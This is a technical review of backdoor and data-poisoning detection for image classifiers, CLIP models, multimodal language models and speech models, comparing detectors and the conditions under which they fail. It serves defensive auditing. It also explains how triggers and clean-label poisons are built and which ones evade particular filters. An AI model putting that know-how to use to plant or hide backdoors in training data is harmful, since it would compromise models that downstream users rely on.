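The best-known package is the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), which IBM started. It includes both activation clustering and spectral signatures, and is widely used but only lightly maintained. According to pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox*, the latest version, 1.20.1, dates from July 2025, and the package was downloaded about 27,700 times in a month. The code repository, *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox*, was still receiving changes in December 2025.

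ART also has two security flaws that let an attacker run code on the user's machine. Debian's *CVE-2026-31228* describes one that affects every version up to 1.20.1. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-31229 adversarial-robustness-toolbox* (2026) covers the other and listed no fixed version in July 2026. Both flaws are in a component for Kubeflow, a system for running machine-learning jobs on a cluster. An auditor who only wants the poison detectors can leave that component out.

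*BackdoorBench* (2024) is better suited to comparing methods because it puts 20 attacks and 32 defences into one codebase with a public leaderboard. An auditor should check how recently its code has changed before relying on it. Tamang's aegis-scan, released in September 2026, is newer and much smaller. It runs spectral signatures and activation clustering and combines their scores, but combining them doesn't help when both methods fail.

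### Why every detector needs an assumption

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) question the idea of treating poisoned examples as outliers. They pasted computer-generated hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. Models trained on the result leaned towards "cat" whenever a picture contained a hat, so the hat worked as a trigger. But an unaltered collection of cat photographs might also contain cats in hats, so the poisoned images would not necessarily be outliers.

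Two datasets of cat images can contain exactly the same files even if an attacker added hats to the cats in one and the owners really dressed up their cats in the other. A detector that has only the files must give the same result for both, so it will be wrong about one of them. More computing power can't fix this, because the files don't record who put the hats there. The detector needs some outside knowledge, for example that cats rarely wear hats or that attackers prefer small patterns.

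Khaddaj and colleagues point out that an attacker could use an image generator to blend in a hat that might otherwise look pasted on. An artificial look is an even weaker clue in synthetic data, where every picture comes from a generator and signs of artificial origin don't prove tampering.

Detection can still work despite this argument, since some assumptions are good ones. The argument also doesn't affect the auditor's task of checking whether the files would teach a model an unwanted shortcut. For that task, hats are a problem in both datasets, and the auditor needs to know who added them only to blame a supplier.

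Earlier defences each rest on an assumption of their own:

- Spectral signatures, activation clustering and SPECTRE assume that poisoned and clean examples separate in a model's representations. Attackers who know this can design poisons that do not stand out, and the approach has also failed on speech.
- Neural Cleanse, which searches a finished model for a trigger, assumes that the trigger is small. A hat need not be.
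- Inverse self-paced learning, a 2021 method, assumes that training on poisoned examples does not improve a model's accuracy on clean ones. A clean-label poison may break this, since it is still a correctly labelled picture.
- Certified defences guarantee that no attack below a certain size can succeed. They assume that the features a model needs occur in more examples than the attacker can alter, but many useful features are rare, so the guarantees cover only very small attacks.

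### Looking for the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues instead propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They reason that if another feature were stronger, it would make a better backdoor, and a detector would have no basis for flagging the trigger first.

They define strength by what one more example does to a model. Let g(k) be the average output of models trained with exactly k examples of a feature, measured on other examples that have that feature. A higher output means more confidence in the given label. The strength is then

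s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

One more picture of a rare dog breed makes a model much better at recognising that breed, while one more picture containing grass changes almost nothing. Adding poisoned examples must also have a strong effect at some point, because a trigger does nothing when the training data contains no such examples and controls the model's output when it contains enough.

To measure strength without knowing the trigger, the researchers trained 100,000 small models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. They then estimated how much including each image in the training data raised or lowered the models' output on every other image. Poisoned images support each other strongly, since each one teaches the models the trigger that the others carry. The detector searches for the group of images with the most mutual support. An exact search would take too long, so it starts from a random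 group and swaps images in and out as long as doing so increases that support. It does this 1,000 times for each of several group sizes and gives high scores to the images that most often end up in the final group.

In eight test settings, the researchers removed the top 10% of images (20% in one case) and retrained. Accuracy on test images that carried the trigger was then at least 83.1% in every setting. In the first setting, with 1.5% of the data poisoned and mislabelled, accuracy was 19.9% with no defence, 19.7% after activation clustering, 20.2% after SPECTRE and 31.0% after spectral signatures. SPECTRE was nearly perfect in its own paper but evidently not against these attacks. After spectral signatures, accuracy exceeded 85% in two of the clean-label settings.

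Inverse self-paced learning beat the new strongest-feature detector in six of the eight settings, but it fell to 71.3% in its worst one. The detector is more consistent, which is some help to an auditor who doesn't know what kind of attack to expect. However, it trains 100,000 models just to find which images belong together, and that is impractical for most datasets.

The assumption failed in one setting, where 5% of the data was poisoned. Every random half of the data contained enough poisoned images for the models to learn the trigger completely, so adding one more made no difference. The measured strength was therefore close to zero, and the AUC for identifying poisoned images by strength was 60.9%. Using random subsets of 30% instead raised the AUC to 99.3%. The researchers found the cause by examining images they knew were poisoned, which an auditor cannot do.

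### Backdoors that nobody planted

Some shortcuts of this kind arise without an attacker. Khaddaj and colleagues note that adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet model classify the image as "tennis ball", whatever else is in it. Earlier researchers found that deer antlers have a similar effect on CIFAR-10.

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, systematically searched 56 downloaded models with no known tampering for such natural backdoors, meaning fixed changes to the input that reliably push a model towards a wrong answer. They found 315, with at least one in every model. A patch covering 0.9% of the picture made one standard image classifier assign 93.82% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images to a single wrong class. A deliberately planted patch that they used for comparison covered 4.6%. The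 effect also occurs in text, where adding the word "tomatoes" flipped 90% of a movie-review model's judgements.

The number means that finding a working trigger in a probe model is not evidence that someone poisoned the data. It does not mean that ordinary pictures often set these backdoors off, because finding such a patch takes a deliberate search with access to the model. Tao and colleagues trace most natural backdoors to the composition of the dataset, such as an object that appears almost only in one class. The remedy is then to change the mix of examples or to retrain the model against the triggers found, which lowered accuracy by less than 2% in their tests. Removing a few outliers would not correct the imbalance.

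### Starting from verified examples

The strongest results on labelled images in 2026 come from detectors that start with a few examples of known status. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) needs 30 images per class that are known to be clean. Like the older methods, it trains a probe model on the suspect data. It then approximates each representation as a weighted average of the clean ones from the same class and subtracts the closest match, which leaves the part that the clean images can't account for.

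An image may have a large remainder only because it shows an unusual cat. Yang and colleagues therefore look for a shift that many remainders in one class share, and examine a class further only if its shift is far larger than is typical of other classes. Within that class, SCR flags images whose remainders extend too far in the direction of the shift. It sets the limit by rebuilding each of the 30 clean images from the other 29 and measuring how far their remainders extend in that direction.

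Spectral signatures fail when half of a class is poisoned, because the clean and poisoned images tie when measured from the class average. Measuring from trusted images instead removes the tie. In the example with eight cats and eight poisoned dogs, the dogs lie 5 units from the clean average along the first number, and the cats lie 1 unit from it.

Across twelve kinds of attack, SCR had an average true positive rate above 99.5% and a false positive rate below 2% on each of three datasets of small photographs (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet). After filtering and retraining, the average attack success rate was below 1%. The evidence is weaker for clean-label attacks. The tests covered only attacks that succeeded more than 80% of the time, and on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet just one of the four clean-label attacks did. SCR also assumes that the attacker targets a single class, since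 it identifies a poisoned class by comparing it with the others.

Its other weak point is its reliance on clean images. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisons that left the label correct. In the same study, a single poisoned image among 100 supposedly clean ones made one detector perform worse than random guessing. An auditor of generated images could use trusted photographs instead, but then every generated image might differ from them in style. SCR's comparison between classes should cancel out a style that all classes share, but not one specific to a single class.

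SAGE, the method of Han and colleagues, uses verified examples of both poisoned and clean images. Its feature extractor trains on a separate dataset, never on the suspect data. The extractor compares each suspect image with every verified one, and a vote weighted by similarity determines whether the suspect image is classified as poisoned. A few dozen verified images can be enough because no part of the model has to be fitted to them.

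The main tests on CIFAR-10 used 500 clean-label poisons with no trigger, designed to make a model misclassify one specific test image. SAGE found at least 480 of them in every setting and discarded less than 2% of the data. It also worked against clean-label backdoors. The only other defence that lowered the attack success rate significantly further also discarded so much data that the final model's accuracy fell below 50%. Verified clean images had to be well spread across the classes, which mattered more than their number. SAGE is most useful after an incident, when investigators have already confirmed a few poisoned images and need to find the rest.

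## Searching millions of captioned images for backdoors

Spectral signatures and most of its successors compare examples within one class. Large collections of web images usually have captions instead of class labels, and generated images can too, since the prompt can serve as a caption. One caption may mention a dog, a beach and a sunset, so there is no "dog" class to search for outliers. Huang and colleagues found a way to search such a collection without labels.

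### How CLIP learns from captions

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns a picture into a representation and the other does the same for a caption, and training adjusts both until a picture and its own caption lie close together. Training uses batches of pairs, 1,024 at a time in these experiments. The loss for picture j, which training tries to reduce, is

Lⱼ = −log [ exp(s(j, j) / τ) / Σₖ exp(s(j, k) / τ) ]

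Here s(j, k) is the similarity between picture j and caption k, and τ is a learned number that controls how much differences in similarity count. The loss is small when the picture is much closer to its own caption than to the other 1,023. A corresponding term compares each caption with its own picture and the others.

A trained CLIP model can sort pictures into categories it never had labels for. It compares a picture with captions such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a banana" and chooses the closest. To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds a trigger to some pictures and gives them captions about bananas. In the clean-label version, the attacker adds the trigger only to pictures whose captions already mention bananas.

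Some older detectors do not need classes, but they can still fail on CLIP. Anti-backdoor learning flags the examples with the lowest training loss, on the theory that models learn triggers quickly. In CLIP, a pair's loss also depends on which other pairs are in its batch. Huang and colleagues suspect that this noise explains the method's AUC of only 28% to 64% with their main image encoder.

### Distance and density

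Huang and colleagues first train a CLIP model on the suspect data to probe it for backdoors. The model places pictures that share a trigger in their own region, far from the clean ones. They then draw random batches of 2,048 pairs and compare each picture with the other pictures and captions in its batch. If 0.01% of the data is poisoned, a poisoned picture has about an 81% chance of being the only one in its batch, in which case its nearest neighbours are clean and far away.

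The simplest score is the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, written k-dist, with k set to 16. A second score, the simplified local outlier factor (SLOF), divides this distance by the same distance for each of the neighbours and takes the average:

SLOF(q) = (1/k) Σ k-dist(q) / k-dist(o), summed over the k nearest neighbours o of q

Points on a line show the difference between the scores. Suppose k is 2, with five clean pictures at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 and a poisoned one at 10. The poisoned picture's nearest neighbours are at 4 and 3, so its 2-dist is 7. Those neighbours have 2-dists of 2 and 1, so the poisoned picture's SLOF is ½ (7/2 + 7/1) = 5.25. The picture at 2 and both its neighbours have a 2-dist of 1, so its SLOF is 1.

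Suppose the dataset also contains five clean pictures of some rarer subject, at 100, 107, 114, 121 and 128. The one at 114 also has a 2-dist of 7, so an auditor can't tell it from the poisoned picture by distance alone. But its two nearest neighbours, at 107 and 121, have a 2-dist of 7 as well, so its SLOF is 1.

The researchers also tested dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO), which raises each ratio in the sum to a power that depends on how the data spreads out around that neighbour. Its results were nearly the same as SLOF's.

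### Results on CC3M

The main tests used CC3M, a public list of links to about 3.3 million captioned web pictures. Some links were dead, so 2.3 million image-caption pairs remained. For most triggers, the researchers did a rough search for the lowest poisoning rate at which the attack worked well, and the final rates ran from 0.01% to 0.1%. They trained CLIP with two kinds of image encoder: ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a transformer that splits each picture into small squares.

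| Trigger | Attack success, ResNet-50 | AUC of SLOF, ResNet-50 | Attack success, ViT-B/16 | AUC of SLOF, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small black-and-white patch | 100.0% | 99.86% | 99.8% | 96.42% |
| The same patch, clean-label | 95.0% | 97.10% | 19.0% | 71.48% |
| Photo filter | 78.7% | 99.61% | 41.4% | 97.71% |
| Slight warping | 83.8% | 99.85% | 12.2% | 96.59% |
| Faint Hello Kitty picture | 75.9% | 99.88% | 95.8% | 88.43% |
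| Faint repeating pattern | 67.3% | 99.69% | 82.9% | 97.33% |
| Three triggers, several targets | 74.7% | 98.74% | 36.2% | 86.16% |

The poor result for clean-label poisoning with ViT-B/16 is less alarming because that attack succeeded only 19% of the time. The Hello Kitty trigger is more serious because it worked well on ViT-B/16 and SLOF still ranked it poorly. Plain k-dist did much better on that trigger, with an AUC of 99.68%.

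Huang and colleagues suggest searching with a ResNet-50 encoder and then training any model on the remaining files. Clean-label poisoning is harder to filter out than its AUC of 97.10% implies. When SLOF catches 95% of these poisoned images, it also flags 11.2% of the clean ones, compared with 0.3% or less for each of the other single triggers in the table.

The pattern held on two other web collections. On CC12M, SLOF scored above 99% for every attack except clean-label poisoning, where it scored 89.7%. On RedCaps, it scored 89.3% for clean-label poisoning and 93.7% for the ordinary patch. None of the three collections was built from generated images.

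The search covered all of CC3M in 15 minutes on four A100 GPUs. On the same hardware, anti-backdoor learning took 4.1 hours and cognitive distillation, which looks for the smallest part of a picture that preserves the model's output, took 11.2 hours. Cognitive distillation was almost as accurate as SLOF on most triggers with ResNet-50, but no better than guessing on clean-label poisoning.

The search takes one GPU-hour, but training the probe model on CC3M takes about 100 more, or roughly 25 hours on the same four GPUs. Training it on CC12M takes about 400 GPU-hours. A trainer who already planned to train a CLIP model of this size would have to train one twice.

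### What a 10% cut removes

At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, about 230 of the 2.3 million pairs are poisoned. Removing the top-scoring 10% discards 230,000 pairs, so at most one in a thousand of them is poisoned.

A well-placed threshold discards far fewer clean pictures. For the patch trigger, SLOF can catch 95% of the poisoned pictures while flagging 0.25% of the clean ones, or about 219 poisoned pictures and 5,750 clean ones. For the Hello Kitty trigger, at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, it flags about 2,185 poisoned pictures and 690 clean ones. But an auditor can't find these thresholds without knowing which pictures are poisoned, and so has to choose a round percentage to remove. Removing 1% was enough against the patch, and 5% to 10% was enough against the other triggers.

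Huang and colleagues removed 10% of the training data, chosen by DAO score, and retrained from scratch with ResNet-50. Attack success fell below 1% for most triggers, but stayed at 9.6% for the photo filter and 15% for three triggers with several targets. Adding a second training objective, which compares pictures with similar pictures, reduced both rates to 0.3% or less.

Removing 230,000 pairs hardly affected the model's accuracy on ImageNet, which fell from 17.0% to 16.2% in the patch experiment and rose slightly in some others. One reason is that some of the discarded pairs were junk, such as placeholder images reading "this image is no longer available" that still carried the original caption. A generated collection has no dead links, so a cut of the same size could remove more images that are useful.

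Ordinary quality filters can discard much more data. *Trust the Model* (2025) describes one that kept only 3,500 of 20,000 pairs from CC3M and CC12M. A trainer who already filters that heavily loses little by discarding another 10%.

### The birthday cake

Huang and colleagues also scored CC3M without planting anything in it, and inspected the highest-ranked pictures by hand. Among them were near-identical pictures, all captioned "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". There were 798 of these, about 0.03% of the dataset, which is three times the share at which a deliberate patch attack succeeds.

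To test whether they acted as a trigger, the researchers adapted Neural Cleanse to CLIP. They searched for a mask m and a pattern Δ such that the altered picture

x′ = m · Δ + (1 − m) · x

moved close to the cake caption for any starting picture x, while the mask stayed small and smooth. On their own model, the recovered pattern succeeded on 92.38% of ImageNet test images. On a public model from the OpenCLIP project, it succeeded on 98.92%.

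This looks like a natural backdoor of the kind found in ordinary classifiers, but the evidence is not quite strong enough to treat it as confirmed, as the paper does. As a control, the researchers ran the same search twice for "a photo of great white shark", and the patterns succeeded only 45.37% and 13.09% of the time. But the shark searches started from random noise, while the cake search started from one of the cake pictures. Starting from a photograph of a shark would have been a fairer comparison. The OpenCLIP model had also trained on CC12M, but the count of 798 is for CC3M.

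The cakes are worth removing whether or not "backdoor" is the right word for them, and counting repeated captions would have found them. Such a count is less useful for generated data, because running one prompt 800 times produces 800 similar pictures with the same caption, and someone may have done this on purpose.

### Why rare poison is easier to find

Local outlier detection, unlike spectral signatures, works better when poisoned examples are rare, because a poisoned image stands out most when the batch contains no others like it.

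In the example on a line, suppose there are poisoned pictures at 10, 11 and 12. The one at 11 now has a neighbour on each side and a 2-dist of 1, just like a clean picture. Raising k to 4 exposes it again, because its fourth-nearest neighbour is 8 away, while the clean pictures at 0 to 4 all have a 4-dist of 4 or less.

The paper's appendix reports tests of the patch trigger at poisoning rates up to 10%. SLOF's AUC was 100% at 0.1% and 1%, and 99.87% at 5%. At 10% it dropped to 63%, while k-dist's was still 95.39%. At that rate, a batch of 2,048 contains about 205 poisoned images, so all 16 nearest neighbours of a poisoned image can be poisoned too. Increasing k to 256, so that the neighbours must include clean images, restored both scores to at least 99.99%.

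Rarity alone cannot explain these results, because detection was still nearly perfect at 5%, when a batch contains about 100 poisoned pictures, far more than 16. The poisoned pictures presumably lie further from one another than clean pictures do, which fits the paper's description of their region as less dense.

Another score in the study, local intrinsic dimensionality, measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. Its AUC fell from 99.29% at a poisoning rate of 0.01% to 0.29% at 1%, so at the higher rate it ranked nearly every poisoned picture as cleaner than the clean ones.

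Huang and colleagues consider poisoning rates of 5% to 10% unrealistic for web data. They cite an estimate that an attacker who buys expired domains linked from a web-scale dataset could poison 0.01% of it for $10, but would need $10,000 to poison 0.1%. The supplier of a generated dataset has no such costs and can put a trigger into a tenth of the files as easily as into one file. An auditor of generated data should therefore use k = 256, or run the search with both k = 16 and k = 256. In the paper's tests at low poisoning rates, the results for k-dist, SLOF and DAO changed little between these two values.

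### Filters that skip the probe model

Two methods from 2026 avoid training on the suspect data by using encoders that others have already trained. One is CASCADE, from *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026). A captioning model produces the representation of a suitable caption for each picture, and CASCADE measures how much better this fits the picture than the supplied caption does. It treats the 100 pairs with the largest gap as probably poisoned. In each attack checked, at least 92% of those pairs were poisoned.

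CASCADE then compares the captions of the uncertain pairs with those 100. Poisoned captions tend to resemble each other because they all name the same target. The auditor can set in advance the share of poison that this step misses, say 5%, but the guarantee is only approximate because it assumes the 100 are a random sample of the poisoned captions, and CASCADE picks the worst mismatches.

On CC3M with 0.5% of pairs poisoned, CASCADE flagged an average of 5.79% of the clean pairs at the threshold that caught every poisoned pair. That is between 11 and 12 clean pairs for each poisoned one. The search added 12 minutes. The paper ranks CASCADE above DAO, but that comparison is unreliable. Several of its AUCs for DAO are identical to those Huang and colleagues had published for ViT-B/16 at a lower poisoning rate, although the stated set-up is ResNet-50 at 0.5%.

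*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) is based on the idea that a few poisoned pairs can change a model only if they all push it the same way. Its filter therefore looks for relationships across the whole collection. If a picture of a dog has a caption about bananas, the caption won't match those of similar pictures. The pair is more suspicious if deleting one phrase removes the mismatch and the same phrase appears in many other suspicious pairs. TraceGuard ranks the pairs on six such measures and uses the rankings to determine how many to remove.

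Across 19 attacks, it removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. In the same tests, the detector of Huang and colleagues caught only 7.4% of the poisoned examples. For patch backdoors, it found 4.8% of the poisoned pairs and flagged 4.95% of the clean ones, which is no better than picking at random. This is hard to reconcile with the original AUC of 99.86% for the same kind of trigger. The new test used only 100,000 pairs from CC3M, which may be too few for a probe to learn representations that separate poisoned pairs from clean ones, but Li and colleagues do not investigate this. Until someone does, the original results are not a reliable guide for an auditor with a small collection.

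In tests with one attack, BadCLIP++, TraceGuard found none of the poison at any of the four poisoning rates below 5%, yet removed 10% of the data each time. It also discarded 5% to 10% of the data in collections that contained no poison, and 20% of a clean mixture from several sources.

High detection rates did not always stop the attack. TraceGuard caught 91.3% of the poisoned pairs in an attack called ToxicTextCLIP, but after retraining the attack still succeeded 94.0% of the time, compared with 93.1% with no filter. In a separate run, removing all the poisoned pairs lowered the success rate to 1.55%.

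### Models that answer questions about pictures

Companies often adapt a multimodal language model, which takes pictures and text and writes an answer, by fine-tuning it on examples a customer supplies. In *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025) first fine-tune the model on the suspect examples, then examine its attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the picture contributes to the answer. When the trigger is a patch in the picture, the attention concentrates on that patch.

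They measure this with Shannon entropy, as LightShed does for its estimates. One of their models divides a picture into 576 parts. Attention spread evenly over all of them has an entropy of about 9.2 bits, while attention on a single part has zero. The method finds the layers where the examples split clearly into a high-entropy and a low-entropy group, averages the entropy over those layers, removes the low group and fine-tunes again. Rong and colleagues report attack success close to zero afterwards. The approach suits a patch better than a faint texture across the whole picture, because the texture doesn't concentrate attention in one place.

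*Beyond Static Cues* (2026) adds measurements of how attention moves as the model writes its answer and of how the output changes when the model gets only the picture or only the text. These measurements also separated poisoned from clean examples when the trigger was in the text or in both the text and the picture.

*Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (2026) keeps every example but replaces its answer. The method hides the parts of each image that most influence the backdoored model, has the model answer again, and fine-tunes it on the new answers. This avoids having to decide how many examples to discard, but it also replaces the original answers of clean examples.

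## Speech recordings, where image detectors failed

Researchers developed activation clustering and spectral signatures on images. On recordings of spoken commands, neither had any meaningful effect on a backdoor whose trigger was a quiet clap. Audio differs from images in several ways, including how a trigger mixes with the surrounding speech.

### How a trigger mixes with speech

A white square in the corner of a photograph replaces the pixels beneath it. A clap in a recording adds to the speech instead. If x is the sequence of speech samples and t is the clap, the poisoned recording is

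y = x + a · t

where a sets the clap's volume. If the speech contributes 1,200 to one sample and the clap contributes 30, the file stores 1,230, and nothing in that number shows where the 30 came from. An auditor can't crop out the clap as if it were a corner of a picture.

Whistles, barking and background music work the same way. Other triggers add no separate sound. *STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists attacks that raise the pitch of a voice, alter its rhythm, change its emotional tone or make it sound as if the speaker were in a particular room. These changes can run through the whole recording, so an auditor can't just look for one suspicious moment.

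*Bloodroot* (2025) repurposes audio watermarks, hidden marks that can show who owns a recording, as triggers for speech models. These triggers kept working after signal filtering, which disabled more conventional ones. If a speech generator watermarks its output and supplies most of the training recordings for one class, a model could conceivably learn to identify that class by the watermark, even without an attacker.

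### What a spectrogram shows

A spectrogram is a picture of the frequencies in a recording. A program cuts the recording into short overlapping slices, often about 25 milliseconds long, and uses a Fourier transform to measure the strength of each frequency in each slice. Time runs from left to right, frequency from bottom to top, and brightness shows strength. A vowel appears as a stack of horizontal bands, a steady whistle as a thin line, and a clap as a narrow vertical stripe, because a short burst contains many frequencies at once.

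A recording can only hold frequencies up to half its sampling rate. At the usual 16,000 samples a second, the limit is 8,000 Hz, while a young person can hear up to about 20,000 Hz. So an auditor can remove a truly ultrasonic trigger by converting every file to 16,000 samples a second, as long as the converter filters out the higher frequencies first. But some results for "ultrasonic" triggers concern sounds people can hear. For instance, *SpeechGuard* (Xin and Lv, 2026) describes a 6,000 Hz pulse as inaudible, though it is well within normal hearing.

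Mohammadi, Sood and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Backdoor Triggered and Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks in Voice Authentication Systems*, use spectrograms to check voice files before training. They look for a trigger that raises the speaker's pitch to hide a short, high tone. For each slice of a recording, the program adds up the energy near the tone's expected frequency and marks the slice if the total is far above the recording's average. It combines pitch and high-frequency energy into a score for each file, then classifies each user's account from all its files. A neural network trained on the results makes a further check.

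The attack success rate was 4.17% on one speech collection, 11.11% on another and 15.22% on the two combined. The 95% to 100% success rate without a defence comes from an earlier paper that used one-second commands, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Between 19% and 29% of the accounts labelled as triggered were false alarms. A larger problem is that the auditor must know which frequencies to check, and a clap or a room's echo has no single identifying frequency.

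### The test on Speech Commands

Google's Speech Commands contains about 105,000 one-second recordings of people saying one of 35 words. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) used it to compare ways of filtering training data. The Johns Hopkins researchers presented the study in December 2023, although a copy appeared online in June 2026.

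The attack added a clap at 10% volume to 10% of the recordings in one class (the source) and changed their labels to another (the target). It succeeded 99.75% of the time without a filter and 99.26% of the time after activation clustering. Spectral signatures removed 70% of the poisoned recordings and 43% of the clean ones, but the attack still succeeded 99.51% of the time.

Removing 70% of the poisoned recordings doesn't help because the attack needs so few. When Thebaud and colleagues varied the number of poisoned recordings, a few dozen were enough to make the success rate rise sharply. Their main test used about 5,400, based on their figure of 54 for 1%, so removing 70% left more than 1,600. Removing 43% of the clean recordings also helped the attacker, because it meant that the poison's share of the dataset fell by only about half.

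The test may also have been unfair to both detectors, which assume that poisoned examples are a minority of their class. Speech Commands has about 3,000 recordings of each word. If the target class was a single word, the 5,400 poisoned recordings outnumbered the genuine ones.

However, the detectors also did badly when poisoned recordings were a minority. In *Detecting Poisoning Attacks against Speech Datasets using Variational Autoencoders*, Mehlman, Shi and colleagues (2023) limited each class to around 3,000 recordings and moved about 300 recordings containing a clap into the target class. They ran the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox versions of activation clustering and spectral signatures, and each either missed many poisoned recordings or flagged many clean ones.

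### Clustering without labels

A model trained with labels has a reason to notice the clap, because the clap predicts the target label. Thebaud and colleagues remove that reason by learning the representations without labels. Their filter works as follows:

1. Train a network on all the recordings with DINO, a method whose name stands for "distillation with no labels". Two copies of the network receive different versions of the same recording, and one learns to match the other's output.
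2. Group the representations with k-means and linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate groups.
3. Find the most common label in each cluster.
4. Keep the recordings with that label and discard the rest.

Suppose a cluster contains 200 recordings of the word "stop", and an attacker has added a clap to ten of them and relabelled those "yes". If the clap is quiet, the network still represents all 200 similarly. The most common label is "stop", so the filter discards the ten labelled "yes".

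In the main test, this reduced attack success to 0.25% and discarded 5.50% of the clean recordings. With no poison in the data, the filter still discarded 5.45%, so the amount it removes doesn't tell an auditor whether anyone attacked the dataset. Results for other triggers varied:

| Trigger and volume | Poisoned recordings removed | Attack success after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Clap, 2% | 99.82% | 0.49% |
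| Clap, 10% | 99.72% | 0.25% |
| Whistle, 10% | 99.82% | 1.23% |
| Background music, 10% | 98.61% | 20.83% |
| Dog's bark, 10% | 97.56% | 22.06% |
| Clap, 50% | 0.02% | 99.51% |

For the music and the bark, the filter missed roughly 75 and 130 recordings, and the attack still worked about a fifth of the time. The filter failed completely on the loud clap, probably because the clap dominated the representations and recordings with it formed their own clusters. Every recording in such a cluster has the target label, so the filter finds no disagreement. A person could easily hear a clap that loud, so listening to a sample from each cluster would also make sense.

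Thebaud and colleagues also tried filtering only one class, assuming that an attacker targets just one. In the main test, this variant discarded only 0.26% of the clean recordings, and attack success was 5.15%. It was less reliable when the source class was small. For one small source class, attack success was 0.25% with one target but 97.53% with another. In the second of these tests, the variant discarded 1.47% of the clean recordings, close to the 1.39% it discarded when there was no poison at all, so it probably filtered the wrong class. The full filter reduced attack success to 0.25% in the same test, so the extra loss of clean data seems worthwhile.

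All these results depend on wrong labels, as does the relabelling test for activation clustering. A correctly labelled "yes" with a clap added still has the most common label in its cluster, so the filter keeps the recording. There is therefore little reason to expect the filter to work on clean-label poisoning, which can be just as effective. In *Clean Label Attacks against SLU Systems*, Li Xinyuan, Joshi and colleagues (2024) poisoned 10% of the training data for a model that interprets spoken requests, without changing any labels, and the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time. Spectral signatures are not a dependable fallback, since Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) report in *DRL-CLBA* that their clean-label poison for speech resists them.

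### Looking for two groups in one class

The filter of Mehlman and colleagues also learns without labels, but then looks for two different groups within each class. It trains a variational autoencoder to compress each recording into a short list of numbers. The method divides each class into two clusters and fits a bell-shaped distribution to each one. It then measures how poorly each cluster's distribution describes the recordings in the other:

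L₁ = −(1/n₂) Σ log P₁(v), summed over the n₂ recordings v in the second cluster

Here P₁ is the distribution fitted to the first cluster. The class's score is the average of L₁ and the same measure with the clusters swapped. A clean class tends to get a low score because it splits into two similar clusters, while poison raises the score by making the clusters differ.

In the main test, the poisoned class scored almost twice as high as the other classes, and clustering separated poisoned from clean recordings with 99.5% accuracy. Removing the poisoned recordings lowered the attack's success rate from 100% to 5%. The same trained network also identified the poisoned class across 220 other attacks on the dataset, with an AUC of about 96%.

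The filter usually failed to identify the poisoned class when the trigger was a clap and the target was the mixed class "other", which contains many different words even when clean. It also failed when only 1% of the source class, about 30 recordings, was poisoned. A similar number, a few dozen, was enough for an attack to succeed in the Johns Hopkins tests, so an attack could be small enough to escape this filter and still work.

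The method does not require a mismatch between labels and clusters, so it might detect some clean-label poison, but Mehlman and colleagues did not test this. The poisoned recordings in these tests contained the wrong words for their labels as well as a clap or whistle, which probably made them easier to separate.

### Checking inputs to a finished model

STEP and SpeechGuard try to determine whether each recording submitted to a finished model contains a trigger. They do not examine training files.

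STEP tests how easily the model's answer changes. It first mixes the recording with other speech at three proportions, five times each. This usually changes the answer for an ordinary recording, but a strong trigger can keep forcing the same answer. STEP then applies 11 milder distortions, such as background noise, a room's echo or a small change of speed. These should not change the answer for an ordinary recording, but they may stop a fragile trigger from working, so the answer changes back. A detector trained only on clean recordings flags unusual patterns in either test. STEP uses only the model's answers.

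Wang and colleagues report an average AUC of 97.92% across seven attacks in their main experiment, which used models that identify speakers. The average equal error rate was 4.54%, measured at the threshold where the share of triggered recordings the detector misses equals the share of clean recordings it wrongly flags. With two simpler kinds of model trained on Speech Commands, the AUC fell to 92.6% and 91.5%. The attacks poisoned 20% of the training data, far more than many backdoors need, and a weaker backdoor might respond differently to the two tests.

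The same experiment shows why methods designed for images can fail on sound:

- SCALE-UP multiplies the values in an input and checks whether the answer stays the same. Speech models often adjust every recording to a standard level first, which cancels the change, and the method's average AUC was 50.01%. On a speaker-verification model without this adjustment, it scored above 98%.
- NEO covers a small part of the input, in this case a tenth of a second, and checks whether the answer changes. Its average AUC was 49.56%. Covering one short stretch cannot remove a trigger that runs through the whole recording.
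- TeCo applies several kinds of distortion and looks for answers that stay unusually stable. These disturbed ordinary speech more than most of the triggers, and the AUC was 22.82%, well below guessing.

An auditor could adapt STEP by training a probe model on the suspect data and then submitting the same files to it. Wang and colleagues did not try this, and a model may give more stable answers for recordings it has trained on, whether or not they contain a trigger. If the error rate stayed the same, STEP would wrongly flag about 4,500 of every 100,000 clean files.

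Xin and Lv published SpeechGuard at a 2024 conference, and it was posted in 2026. It also mixes each recording with other sounds, and flags the recording if the model's answers vary too little. With the threshold set to flag 5% of clean recordings, it missed 0% to 10% of triggered ones, depending on the dataset, model and trigger.

SpeechGuard then tries to clean the flagged recordings. An autoencoder produces a mask over the spectrogram, with values near 1 to keep speech and near 0 to remove the trigger. Multiplying the spectrogram by the mask reduced attack success from at least 97.95% to at most 9.38%. The model then recognised between 61.09% and 95.18% of the cleaned words correctly. It did worst when the trigger was random noise, which spreads across the spectrogram and overlaps more of the speech.

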